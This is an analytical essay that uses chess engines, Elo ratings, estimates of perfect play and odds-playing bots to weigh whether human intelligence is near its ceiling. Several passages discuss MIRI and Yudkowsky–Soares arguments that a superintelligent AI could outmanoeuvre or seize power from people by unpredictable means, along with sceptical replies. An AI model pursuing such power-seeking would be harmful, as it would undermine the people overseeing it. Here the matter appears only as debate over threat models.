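# Is human intelligence near its maximum? What chess engines do and do not show

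## The argument from game-playing machines, and the terms it needs

Judging whether human intelligence is near its maximum means comparing how well people do mental work with how well anyone or anything could do it. For most work nobody can make that comparison, because nobody knows what the best possible result looks like. Board games have fixed rules and a clear score, which makes the comparison easier, so much of the debate about machine intelligence starts with them.

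Chess is the usual example. An engine is a computer program that plays a board game, and chess engines took about half a century to overtake people. The timeline in *Chess and Informatics* begins with papers by Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and others in the 1950s. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet two computer scientists $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. He won, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5 to 1.5. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3.5 to 2.5. Engines have kept improving, and the best human players now have no realistic chance in a match against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines.

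Some writers infer that human thinking is far from the best possible, and that a more capable machine could take advantage of the gap. Others reply that chess is an unusual task, that chance and chaos limit any mind, and that people already do about as well as possible on much of what matters. In this report, the *optimum* for a task is the best result any player or solver could reach with the information available. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the optimum.

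### The argument in four steps

1. Engines play chess far better than the best people.
2. So the best human chess thinking is far from the optimum.
3. So human thinking about other things is probably far from the optimum too.
4. So a system that thinks better than people in general could beat them in contests that matter, by means they cannot foresee.

The inference from step 1 to step 2 is safe. If one player loses nearly every game to another, on the same board and with the same information, then the loser missed better moves. We can conclude this without knowing what perfect chess looks like. The engine's lead is a minimum for the headroom, and perfect play may be much better than the engine's.

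Step 3 extends the argument beyond board games. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, defends this step in *The Problem* (2025) by arguing that once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than people. Its recent examples are board games and the prediction of protein structures. MIRI adds that people are very far from optimal even at mental arithmetic. This pattern of automation is real, but the sample is skewed because it contains only tasks that somebody managed to automate, and those lean heavily towards tasks with clear rules and a quick way of checking the answer.

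Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes the same step in a satire, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025). Mr. Humman, a mediocre club player, believes that nobody can be truly better at chess than the players in a certain "top tier", in which he includes himself. He then makes the same claim about human intelligence. The story is a good argument against the view that a better mind is impossible in principle. It doesn't address how much better a mind could be at tasks such as running an election campaign, which is what the more careful sceptics dispute.

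For step 4, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess again, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (A superintelligence, in this literature, is an AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities.) A person who plays Stockfish 17 can easily predict who will win but cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI systems that act in the real world: the more capable the system, the harder its actions are to predict and the more likely it is to reach its goal. In the book they call such predictions "easy calls", as Steven Adler explains in a review. For example, it is easy to predict that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, whatever path the individual molecules take.

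A player can be confident of a game's result without being able to predict any of the moves that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum article named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a player facing Deep Blue assigns a probability to each of its legal moves. If there are 20 and the player has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. Now suppose a second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the player had underrated.

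Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot sharply predict what it can and cannot do. A strong chess engine is uncontainable for a novice on the chessboard but containable off it, because the novice knows that the engine will not reach out and upset the board. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player is containable in that game, since people can play it perfectly too. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent wins by using facts that we lack, so we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. Yudkowsky's example is a person of the 11th century who wants to cool a house and could make sense of running river water over nearby surfaces, but not of a sketch of an air conditioner.

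Surprise alone does not prove superiority. Yudkowsky notes that a program can baffle people by searching where they find it hard to search, even if it is worse than they are overall. The strong form of this idea is also hard to test. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, thinks a superintelligent AI would probably have options that people could not have dreamed of, but he points out that no human author can give an example of one. Games help somewhat, because people can examine a move they would never have thought of after an engine has played it.

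So the argument rests on two inferences that need testing. The first is from chess to other tasks, but large headroom in chess may be weak evidence of headroom in medicine or diplomacy. The second is from losing a game to being exploitable, as a person or as a society. We are confident that Stockfish will win because it has a long record of wins in a game where better play reliably produces better results. If the contest were calling coin tosses, the cleverer party would win half the time, and the same confidence would be misplaced.

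### The reply from *AI as Normal Technology*

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that games give misleading intuitions about superintelligence. They grant that human abilities have important limits, notably speed, which they think explains why machines far outplay people at chess and why a person paired with an engine can hardly do better than defer to it. But they argue that few real tasks require long calculations at high speed or very fast reactions. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole.

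However, speed, together with memory, can in a sense explain any advantage a computer will ever have over a patient human. A character in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* remarks that an immortal human could in principle simulate a large language model with pen and paper. Likewise, a person with Stockfish's source code and enough centuries could work out every one of its moves. On this broad reading, the claim that speed seldom matters means that few real tasks would go better with vastly more computation. That sounds right for choosing a restaurant, but whether it holds for proving theorems or designing drugs is an open empirical question that reflecting on chess will not settle.

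Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided people. Because people use tools, including AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that a chess player who does not want to be humiliated by an engine can run a copy of it, play what it recommends, and have about a 50/50 chance. This is a good answer to the worry about exploitation, provided that the person has access to an AI about as strong as the opponent's and can trust its advice. But it doesn't address human thinking, because a person who copies an engine's moves contributes nothing to them, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede for chess, and the unaided player's headroom is unchanged.

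Their boldest claim concerns the ceiling itself. In many areas, they think, there is a high *irreducible error*, meaning prediction error that no forecaster can remove, because nothing that anyone can know beforehand fixes the outcome. People, they say, are already close to that limit. They name two such areas and make a prediction about each:

- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools.
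- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

The words about self-interest matter. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of machine persuasion are usually too easy. In one evaluation of language models, some tests only recorded whether people believed a claim at the end of a conversation. In others, people were asked to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people do voluntarily anyway. Success on such tests is weak evidence that a machine could talk somebody into a dangerous act.

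Both predictions could prove false, which makes them more useful than most of what either side has written, but they are rather loose. The two authors admit that they do not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (stating probabilities that do not match how often things happen) and limited patience in persuaders. The word "meaningfully" makes the predictions looser still. The idea of irreducible error also fits forecasting better than persuasion. How well anyone can forecast an election depends on how much of the result is knowable in advance, while persuasion depends on how firmly people resist, which has less to do with chance.

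By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing advanced AI as a transformative technology. They expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but thought the pace of its effects on society would depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability.

The reviewer at Understanding AI questions the other inference, that people who lose to a machine at a game can also be exploited by it. Chess players see the whole board, but generals and governments have to act on incomplete information. The rules of chess are also simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Finally, both sides in chess start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that tried to seize power would start with far fewer resources than the states and companies opposing it. This last objection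 has a direct counterpart in chess, the odds game, in which the stronger side starts with one or more pieces missing.

### Minimax play, best response and exploitability

In a game against an opponent, "the best result" has two meanings, and the argument uses both. *Minimax play* secures the best result a player can guarantee against a perfect opponent. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a particular opponent, given that opponent's mistakes. A player's *exploitability* is how much worse the player does against a best response than perfect play would guarantee.

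In rock-paper-scissors, let a win score 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Minimax play is to throw each hand at random with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average of 0 against any opponent. Suppose a player instead throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always throws paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, for an average gain of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 points a game. Always throwing scissors would lose an average of 0.10 points a game, and always throwing rock would break even. Always throwing paper is therefore a best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.10. In general, if a player throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the exploitability is the largest of r − s, p − r and s − p.

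An opponent who sticks to minimax play gains nothing on average from this player, because the equal mix averages 0 against every strategy. Perfect play in the minimax sense can therefore leave mistakes unpunished. Punishing them is risky, because an opponent who always throws paper is far more exploitable than this player and would lose a full point a game to anyone who switched to constant scissors. It is also slow. Over 100 games, constant paper gains 10 points on average, while luck typically moves the total by about 8 points in either direction.

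A player can be predictable even if they use every move equally often. Someone who throws rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation uses each a third of the time and will break even on average against opponents who choose at random, but an opponent who spots the rotation wins every game. A player can therefore have a respectable record and still be easy for the right opponent to beat.

There can also be headroom without exploitability. Weather forecasters may have plenty of headroom, but the atmosphere isn't an opponent that can exploit their errors. Outside games, the definition of exploitability also somewhat overstates how vulnerable people are, because it holds the victim's strategy fixed while the opponent finds the best reply to it. People who keep losing to paper in rock-paper-scissors tend to notice and either change what they throw or stop playing. How much a real adversary could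 gain at the expense of a person or a society depends on how fast it learns their mistakes, how often it can exploit them, and whether they can withdraw.

### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players measure strength with the *Elo rating*, a number set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the opponent's rating is higher by D points, a player's expected score per game is

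E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

In Yudkowsky's story, Mr. Humman puts his chances against a visiting International Master rated 2400 at 40%. A sceptical neighbour tells him that this would require a rating of about 2330. The formula gives the same result. When D is 70, 10^(70/400) is about 1.50, so E is 1/2.50, or 0.40. Each further 400 points of lead multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

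The system works because results in chess are mostly transitive, meaning that if Ann usually beats Bob and Bob usually beats Carl, then Ann will usually beat Carl. It does not assume that players carry a single quantity of skill in their heads. Ratings fail when results are not transitive. For example, if one player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors, each beats one of the others every time and loses to the other, and no set of ratings can reproduce those results.

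The Elo scale has two shortcomings as a measure of human limits. First, it measures how far one player is above another, but it has no maximum, so it cannot show how far either is below perfect play. Second, a rating depends on the opponents a player has faced, so it does not reflect a weakness that none of them knows how to exploit.

### How headroom can be small

People can be close to the optimum at a task because it is easy. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) gives tic-tac-toe as a case of perfect human play, and lists choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number as tasks where people already get most of the available value. A machine might do these things faster or more cheaply, but it could not do them much better.

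People can also be close to the optimum because a task is so hard that nobody can do it well. A novice, an expert and a superintelligence would all call a fair coin correctly half the time. Some physical systems are almost as hard to predict. In a pinball example from AI Impacts, an uncertainty the size of an atom in the ball's position grows to the size of the table's disks after 12 bounces, and prediction beyond that point is impossible in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that geopolitical forecasting is more like calling a coin toss than playing chess.

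Unlike tic-tac-toe, chess is too complicated for people to play perfectly, and unlike a coin toss, it is regular enough that deeper calculation keeps improving play. A task needs both properties to have large headroom, and it is often unclear whether a task has them until something better than a person attempts it. Even when people tie with the best machine of the day, both may be far below the optimum. Kasparov and Deep Blue finished one point apart in 1997, and later engines are far stronger than either.

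## Ordinary chess: how far people are from engines and from perfect play

Magnus Carlsen leads the December 2026 rankings of FIDE, the international chess federation, with an Elo rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). That is his lowest rating since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. Carlsen also holds the record for the highest rating by a person, 2882, according to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*.

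Volunteers compile separate rating lists for engines from games between engines. In February 2026, one such list, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 on one processor. Stockfish 19 has since come out, and its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18. At face value, Stockfish 18's 3612 is 808 points above Carlsen's 2804. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would then score just under 1 point in 100 games, or roughly two draws and 98 losses.

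The gap is certainly large, but the figure of 808 points is uncertain. Adding 200 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction within that pool unchanged. Only games between two pools can put their ratings on a common scale, and grandmasters and top engines hardly ever play each other on even terms. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and at 3829 in Chess324, which also shuffles the starting position. Those ratings would predict scores of about 0.06% and 0.3% for Carlsen, who is rated 2804. Banks strongly advises looking at several lists.

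A time handicap shows the gap more directly. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that Stockfish 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match, but later versions of Stockfish are much stronger.

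### Rating players by the quality of their moves

To estimate how far people and engines are from perfect play, we need to measure the quality of their moves. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) introduced a way to do this, using an engine so much stronger than the best people that its evaluations can be treated as nearly perfect. Measuring moves also gives a larger sample than counting game results. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, but those games contain around 1,500 important decisions (Regan, 2012, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*).

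The method works as follows:

1. The engine searches each position and gives every reasonable move a value in pawns. Regan leaves out the first eight moves of a game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead.
2. Regan compares each move with the best one and scales the loss, because people are less careful about small differences when one side is already well ahead. Going from +1 to 0 counts as ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69. Going from +3 to +2 also loses a pawn, but counts as only ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29.
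3. A statistical fit to the player's choices yields two numbers: sensitivity (s), which is small for players who notice small differences, and consistency (c), which is large for players who rarely choose very bad moves.
4. From s and c, Regan projects the average error the player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games of 2005 to 2007, so that everyone faces the same test.
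5. A straight-line rule turns this average error into a rating.

The model behind the fit is that a player chooses the best move with some probability p₀, and a move with scaled loss δ with probability

p = p₀^a, where a = e^((δ/s)^c).

A worse move has a larger exponent and so a smaller probability. (The inner exponent has a minus sign in the 2012 draft, evidently by mistake, since that would make worse moves more likely.) Suppose a position is level and has only two sensible moves, one of which loses 0.65 of a pawn, so that δ is 0.50. With Regan's fitted values, a player rated 2700 chooses the worse move about 14% of the time, and a player rated 2200 about 20% of the time. The difference between a world-class player and an ordinary master is small in a single position, but it adds up over a game.

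On the reference positions, Regan projected an average error of 0.0572 for players rated 2700 and 0.0883 for players rated 2200. The straight line through these and the four rating levels in between is

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × AE,

where IPR is the "intrinsic performance rating" and AE the average error. Each extra 0.01 of average error costs about 154 points.

### What rating would perfect play have?

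A player who never erred would have an AE of 0 and therefore a rating of 3571. Regan concluded that perfect play rates under 3600, at least as judged by the engine used for the analysis, Rybka 3, searching to a depth of 13.

Regan offered a check on this figure that doesn't depend on the fit. Suppose Vladimir Kramnik, then rated about 2800, drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest. He would score half a point from 50 games, or 1%. Setting E = 0.01 in the Elo formula gives 10^(D/400) = 99, so the rating gap D is about 798 points and the perfect opponent's rating is about 3598.

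The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of one draw in fifty games. If Kramnik drew only one game in 500, the cap would rise to about 4000, and at one in 5,000, to about 4400. Nobody has the data to tell what the true rate is.

The fitted line has problems too. It is based on players rated 2200 to 2700, and it reaches zero error 871 points above the best of them. Zero error also means only that Rybka never rated another move higher than the one played. A perfect player would sometimes choose a move that Rybka rates lower, and the method would count that as a mistake. Rybka always plays the move it rates highest, so the method would give it 3571 at that depth. But a March 2013 list posted in the forum thread *Merger of the Also-Rans and CCRL 40/4* has the newer Rybka 4.1 at 3202 and the leader, Houdini 3, at 3320. The rating pools are different, so the mismatch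 proves little by itself, but it is a reason not to rely on the intercept.

Later engines passed the estimate of 3571 on their own rating lists. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero became the first program on that list to pass 3600, with a rating of 3610. Because these lists have their own scales, 3610 does not strictly contradict 3571. Stockfish's own tests are better evidence that engines are still some way from perfect play. Developers test a new version against an old one in pairs of games, with the same opening in both games and the colours swapped. A perfect player can never lose a pair, because any disadvantage it gets from the opening in one game is an advantage in the other. Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against Stockfish 18 as it loses. Both versions lose some pairs, so both still make mistakes.

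In later seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan defines a "top-class" strategy as one that can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent. He suggests that the best engines may already be top-class if they randomise their play a little. Without randomising, an opponent who knew the program in advance could steer towards positions that it misplays. A score of 25% corresponds to a rating deficit of 191 points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be more than about 200 points better. Regan takes 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

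That rests on a plausible guess about Stockfish, and the human data settle the matter poorly, according to the notes. A straight-line fit to one set of recent classical games put zero error at a rating of 3193, well below existing engines. Extrapolating the share of moves that match the engine's first choice to 100% gave a rating above 5000. But a 100% match is a strange target, because major engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time at the search depths Regan uses. Regan estimates that the analysis has good resolution up to about 3100 and mostly measures noise beyond that.

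Other methods give much higher figures. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to the share of drawn games at different ratings and found that the line reaches 100% at about 5,240. Ferreira (2013) had the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at depths of 6 to 20 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and found a gain of about 66 points per ply, with the 20-ply version at about 2,894. If the gain stayed the same up to 80 plies, the length of a 40-move game, the rating would be about 6,870. For a 64-move game, which is closer to the average length of games between engines, it would be about 10,050.

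These estimates differ by thousands of points because each extends a trend far beyond its data, where small changes in the trend greatly change the result. Ferreira's figures lead to 6,870 at 80 plies, but they would lead to about 4,100 if each ply beyond the twentieth added 5% less than the one before, and to about 3,490 if each added 10% less. Rutman's straight line has a similar weakness, because the share of draws could rise more and more slowly as it approaches 100%. I would put more weight on Regan's range than on the higher figures, though not much.

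### Which perfect player?

Another difficulty would remain even with better data. Nearly all chess players and programmers believe that the game is a draw with best play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, many moves in most positions are "perfect" in the minimax sense because they preserve the draw. A minimax player that chose among these moves at random would probably open by pushing a rook's pawn one square as often as with a normal opening move. It would needlessly drift into worse positions until only a few moves still preserved the draw, and then it would play one of those. It would never lose, but Stockfish would easily draw with it, and weaker opponents often would too.

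Suppose, for illustration, that this player wins half its games against opponents rated 2000 and draws the other half. Its 75% score corresponds to a rating of about 2190. If it also wins 2 games in 100 against opponents rated 2800 and draws the other 98, its 51% score there corresponds to a rating of about 2807. Stockfish makes mistakes that this player never would, but it would beat the opponents rated 2000 nearly every time.

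The random player would win far more games if Stockfish chose among its drawing moves, and it would still be perfect in theory. A player designed to score as well as possible against Stockfish might even play a losing move on purpose when Stockfish would miss the refutation. The rating of "perfect play" therefore depends on which of these players is meant and whom it plays against.

Exploitability, as defined earlier, avoids most of this problem. If chess is a draw, perfect play guarantees an average of at least half a point per game. If Carlsen can expect about 0.01 points per game against Stockfish, his exploitability is at least 0.49 out of a possible 0.50. Even the strongest possible opponent could therefore do almost no better against people than Stockfish does, whether perfect play rates 3,600 or 6,900. The rating of perfect play does matter for engines, whose room for improvement could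 be anything from modest to very large.

### Why more search helps less and less

An engine searches by looking at its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. With about 30 legal moves in each position, every further ply (one move by one side) multiplies the number of lines by about 30. According to its developers, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. At 500 million a second, checking every line would take about 1.5 seconds for six plies, 22 minutes for eight and nearly two weeks for ten. Engines search much deeper than this because they skip most lines as unpromising, but the number of positions they examine still grows exponentially with depth. Each doubling of speed therefore adds only a fraction of a ply, so even if every ply added the same number of Elo points, a doubling would add only a fraction of them.

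Draws shrink the rating gains further. Suppose an engine wins three times as many games as it loses against an older version. If 20% of the games are draws, it wins 60% and loses 20%, for a score of 70% and a rating lead of 147 points. If 90% are draws, it wins 7.5% and loses 2.5%, for a score of 52.5% and a lead of 17 points. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* says that when ratings count only wins and losses, the gains from extra thinking time do not shrink and may grow.

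A flattening Elo curve is weak evidence that engines are close to perfect. The curve may flatten because engines have few mistakes left to correct, or because a slightly weaker player can usually still draw at chess. Both are probably true to some extent.

### Does speed explain the engines' lead?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machines' lead in chess to speed. One way to test this is to see how well a machine plays without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess site, and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. They then trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict these estimates. The network scores each legal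 move once and plays the one with the highest score. It runs no search procedure, and it can't rely on memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (very fast games) against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and it solved 95.4% of a set of puzzles. Its rating against other programs there was only 2299. The two ratings come from separate pools of opponents, and programs may also be better at punishing the tactical slips that people miss in fast games. We therefore can't infer much about how the network would do against Carlsen in a slow game, but it still plays at a level few people reach, and it does so without searching ahead.

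A defender of the speed explanation can answer that the calculation took place earlier. Stockfish spent about 8,864 days of computing time, or 24 years, producing the training data, so the network's "intuition" condenses an enormous search. The DeepMind network also does a lot of computation for each move, about 427 billion arithmetic operations according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024). But that paper's own network, which represents the geometry of the board better, played slightly more strongly with about a thirtieth of that computation.

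Adding search back to a network makes it much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, Leela's network for proposing moves was rated 2292 by itself and 2858, or 566 points higher, when it could run 400 simulated lines of play per move. Stockfish examines millions of positions, yet Leela with 400 simulations still finished ahead of Stockfish 16 with 50 milliseconds for each legal move (2711). Stockfish reached 2935 when it used about the same total time for one search of the whole position, so how a program uses its time evidently matters as well as how much it can calculate.

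Stockfish's history supports the same conclusion. Stockfish 12 introduced a small neural network for judging positions, and Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put the gain at about 130 Elo points. Stockfish's developers say that users who upgrade from version 14 to version 17 can get analysis of roughly the same quality at least six times faster.

Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, argues that engines began to beat people easily only when programmers combined calculation with learned judgement. He contrasts chess with multiplication, where a cheap phone can do more in one second than a person could in a lifetime. This contrast suggests that the brain is fairly well suited to chess. But Newman understates what calculation alone could do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without learned judgement of this kind, and the estimate that an engine could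 match the champion with a thousandth of the time was for Stockfish 11, the last version before Stockfish added a neural network.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that speed was enough to beat people, but it explains only part of the engines' lead. Engines now also judge positions better than older engines did, and a program with excellent judgement needs surprisingly little search. People have room to improve their judgement too, and more time on the clock would not fix that shortfall.

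### A century of better human play

The best chess players have improved too much since 1900 for the top players of that time to have been near the limit of what a human brain can do at the game. Stafford describes work by Strittmatter and others (2020), who counted how often players in 125 years of professional tournament games chose the move that Stockfish rates best. The share rose steadily with the players' year of birth, and faster for those born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn from strong engines at home.

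Some of this may be memory, because modern players learn long opening sequences with an engine's help, which raises the number of matching moves without better thinking at the board. Memorization affects Regan's ratings less, since they skip the first eight moves, and they also show a large rise. Regan rates the play in a four-player tournament in St Petersburg in 1896 at 2390, and the pooled moves of the strongest tournaments between 1996 and early 2012 at 2742. Howard Staunton, a leading player of the 1840s, gets 1940 for his major matches, the level of a decent club player today.

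Individual results on this scale need careful interpretation because some positions are much easier to play well than others. José Raúl Capablanca gets 2936 for one tournament in 1927. In the long world championship match that began in 1984, Karpov and Kasparov get a combined 3002 for games 10 to 29, of which most were draws and many were short. That figure probably doesn't mean that both men briefly played 200 points better than anyone alive today. Current ratings based on move quality can also differ considerably from ratings based on results. In November 2026, ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) listed Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan first with 2898, while his Elo rating was 2778.

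Regan and Haworth found little or no inflation in Elo ratings since the 1970s, so a rating of 2600 meant about the same quality of play then as it did in the 2000s. The rise in ratings therefore reflects better play, and better teaching, including the use of computers, probably accounts for much of it. The gain of about 350 points in a century is substantial, but it is less than half of the present gap to Stockfish.

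### Positions that people judge better than Stockfish

Even at chess, engines are not better than people in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a position where White has extra pieces but no way of using them, and Black only has to keep moving the king. Players call such a defence a fortress. Most people who know the rules can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluated it as a clear win for White. The engine has trouble because nothing happens within the range of its search. The game ends only under the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which can be 100 plies away.

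Fortresses also occur in real games. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game between Stockfish and a version of Leela that used a network they had trained, in which Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the position as +7 in its own favor. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, with no search, put the chance of a draw at 76% and found the only move that holds the draw. In another game Leela trapped a rook, and Stockfish took several more moves to evaluate its own position as worse, despite searching hundreds of millions of positions.

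This is a problem for anyone who uses an engine to measure human error, since a person who correctly heads for a fortress will seem to have blundered. The weakness does not help people much against Stockfish, because they usually lose long before reaching such a position. It is also shrinking, as Stockfish's developers report that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions.

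A commenter on the essay explains why the fix took so long. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games against the existing version, and fortresses are so rare that code for detecting them seldom improved the results enough to be included. The test favors changes that win more games against an almost identical engine from a roughly level start, so it doesn't measure how well the engine anticipates the mistakes people tend to make or plays when a piece down.

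## Chess with missing pieces: an engine built to exploit human mistakes

Masters of the 18th and 19th centuries often gave amateurs odds of one or more pieces, usually when playing for money. Today people take odds from engines, because level games against them are hopeless. A person who is a knight or a rook ahead starts with a winning position, so the engine can score only if the person makes mistakes. The bigger the handicap, the more serious or frequent those mistakes have to be.

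### Why ordinary engines play badly when a piece down

An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This works well in a level position, because a move that holds up against the best reply usually does well against weaker ones too. But when the engine is a knight down, every move loses against the best replies, so it picks the move that loses by the smallest margin, even if the win is easy for the opponent to find.

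Suppose an engine can choose between two moves. A quiet move gives it an expected 0.15 points against any sensible reply. A trap gives it 0.90 points if the opponent makes the natural reply, but only 0.05 if the opponent finds the one refutation. An engine that scores each move by the opponent's best reply plays the quiet move. Against a person who makes the natural reply 80% of the time, the trap gives an expected 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73 points. The trap is the better choice against anyone who falls for it more than about 12% of the time.

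Uri Blass, who organises odds events, gives a real example in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). In a famous game by the early program Kaissa, one king move allowed a forced mate that started with a queen sacrifice. Kaissa gave up a rook instead, which also lost, and according to Blass today's top engines also give up the rook. A strong grandmaster short of time might miss the mate but would not miss a free rook.

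Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who co-wrote the engine Komodo, noticed the same weakness in its 2016 match with Hikaru Nakamura. In one game, Komodo made an exchange that made the draw easier for Nakamura to hold. Kaufman wrote in his notes, published in ChessBase's *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo* (2016), that computers expect the opponent to see what they see, "a poor assumption for a handicap game". More calculation doesn't fix this. In *Komodo Dragon vs. GM Perelshteyn, knight odds match*, Kaufman reports simulations in which a later version of Komodo, playing a knight down, did no better with more time than in a blitz game.

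### How the Leela odds bots work

Volunteers have since adapted Leela Chess Zero, the neural-network engine, to play with missing pieces. They made three main changes, over about 15 months.

The first was a setting called contempt. Leela's network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and contempt adjusts these for a difference in strength between the players. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that when the user sets the opponent's strength to, say, 400 points below Leela's, Leela plays more sharply. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), the first knight-odds bot treated its opponent as a 2800 player and itself as a 3300 player. Contempt models the opponent as weaker overall, but doesn't model which mistakes people tend to make.

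The second change was to train networks for odds games. Ordinary networks had seen few positions with so many missing pieces and judged them badly. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* says that when both bishops were gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate" them back onto the board. To make training data, the developers had a Leela network play with pieces missing against a network that imitates people, such as Maia, which learned from human games. Because the two never swapped sides, the new network learned strong play for one side and human play for the other, which helps it look for moves that people are likely to miss. According to Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, while starting from scratch would have taken millions.

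The third change was to the search itself. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, starts from an odd observation: with ordinary search, Leela's odds play improved up to a certain amount of calculation and then got worse. The reason lies in how the search works. Leela explores a tree of possible positions, one visit at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

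where Q is the average result so far of lines starting with that move, P is the probability that the network gives the move beforehand, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term steers early visits towards moves that look plausible. As visits accumulate, Q takes over.

The search applies this rule to the opponent's moves too, with results counted from the opponent's side. In the trap example, early visits mostly go to the natural reply, so the trap gets a high value. Later, the search finds the refutation and gives it more of the visits, so the trap's value falls towards 0.05. With enough time, Leela rejects every trap and plays like an ordinary engine.

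Joshi's method stops this shift. Once a position with the opponent to move has been visited a set number of times, N_scl, the search fixes the share of visits each reply has received. It then picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, however good or bad they turn out to be. Leela's own moves still get the full search, so in effect it plans against an opponent who looked at the position only briefly. If N_scl is 5, and four of the first five visits go to the natural reply and one to the refutation, every later visit has an 80% chance of following the natural reply, and the trap keeps its value of about 0.73.

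Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Search-contempt added about 150 Elo points against people online. But because the search never lets the opponent's replies improve, it can choose a move that has a simple refutation. The developers now split the visits between ordinary search, which catches most blunders, and sampling from the frozen replies.

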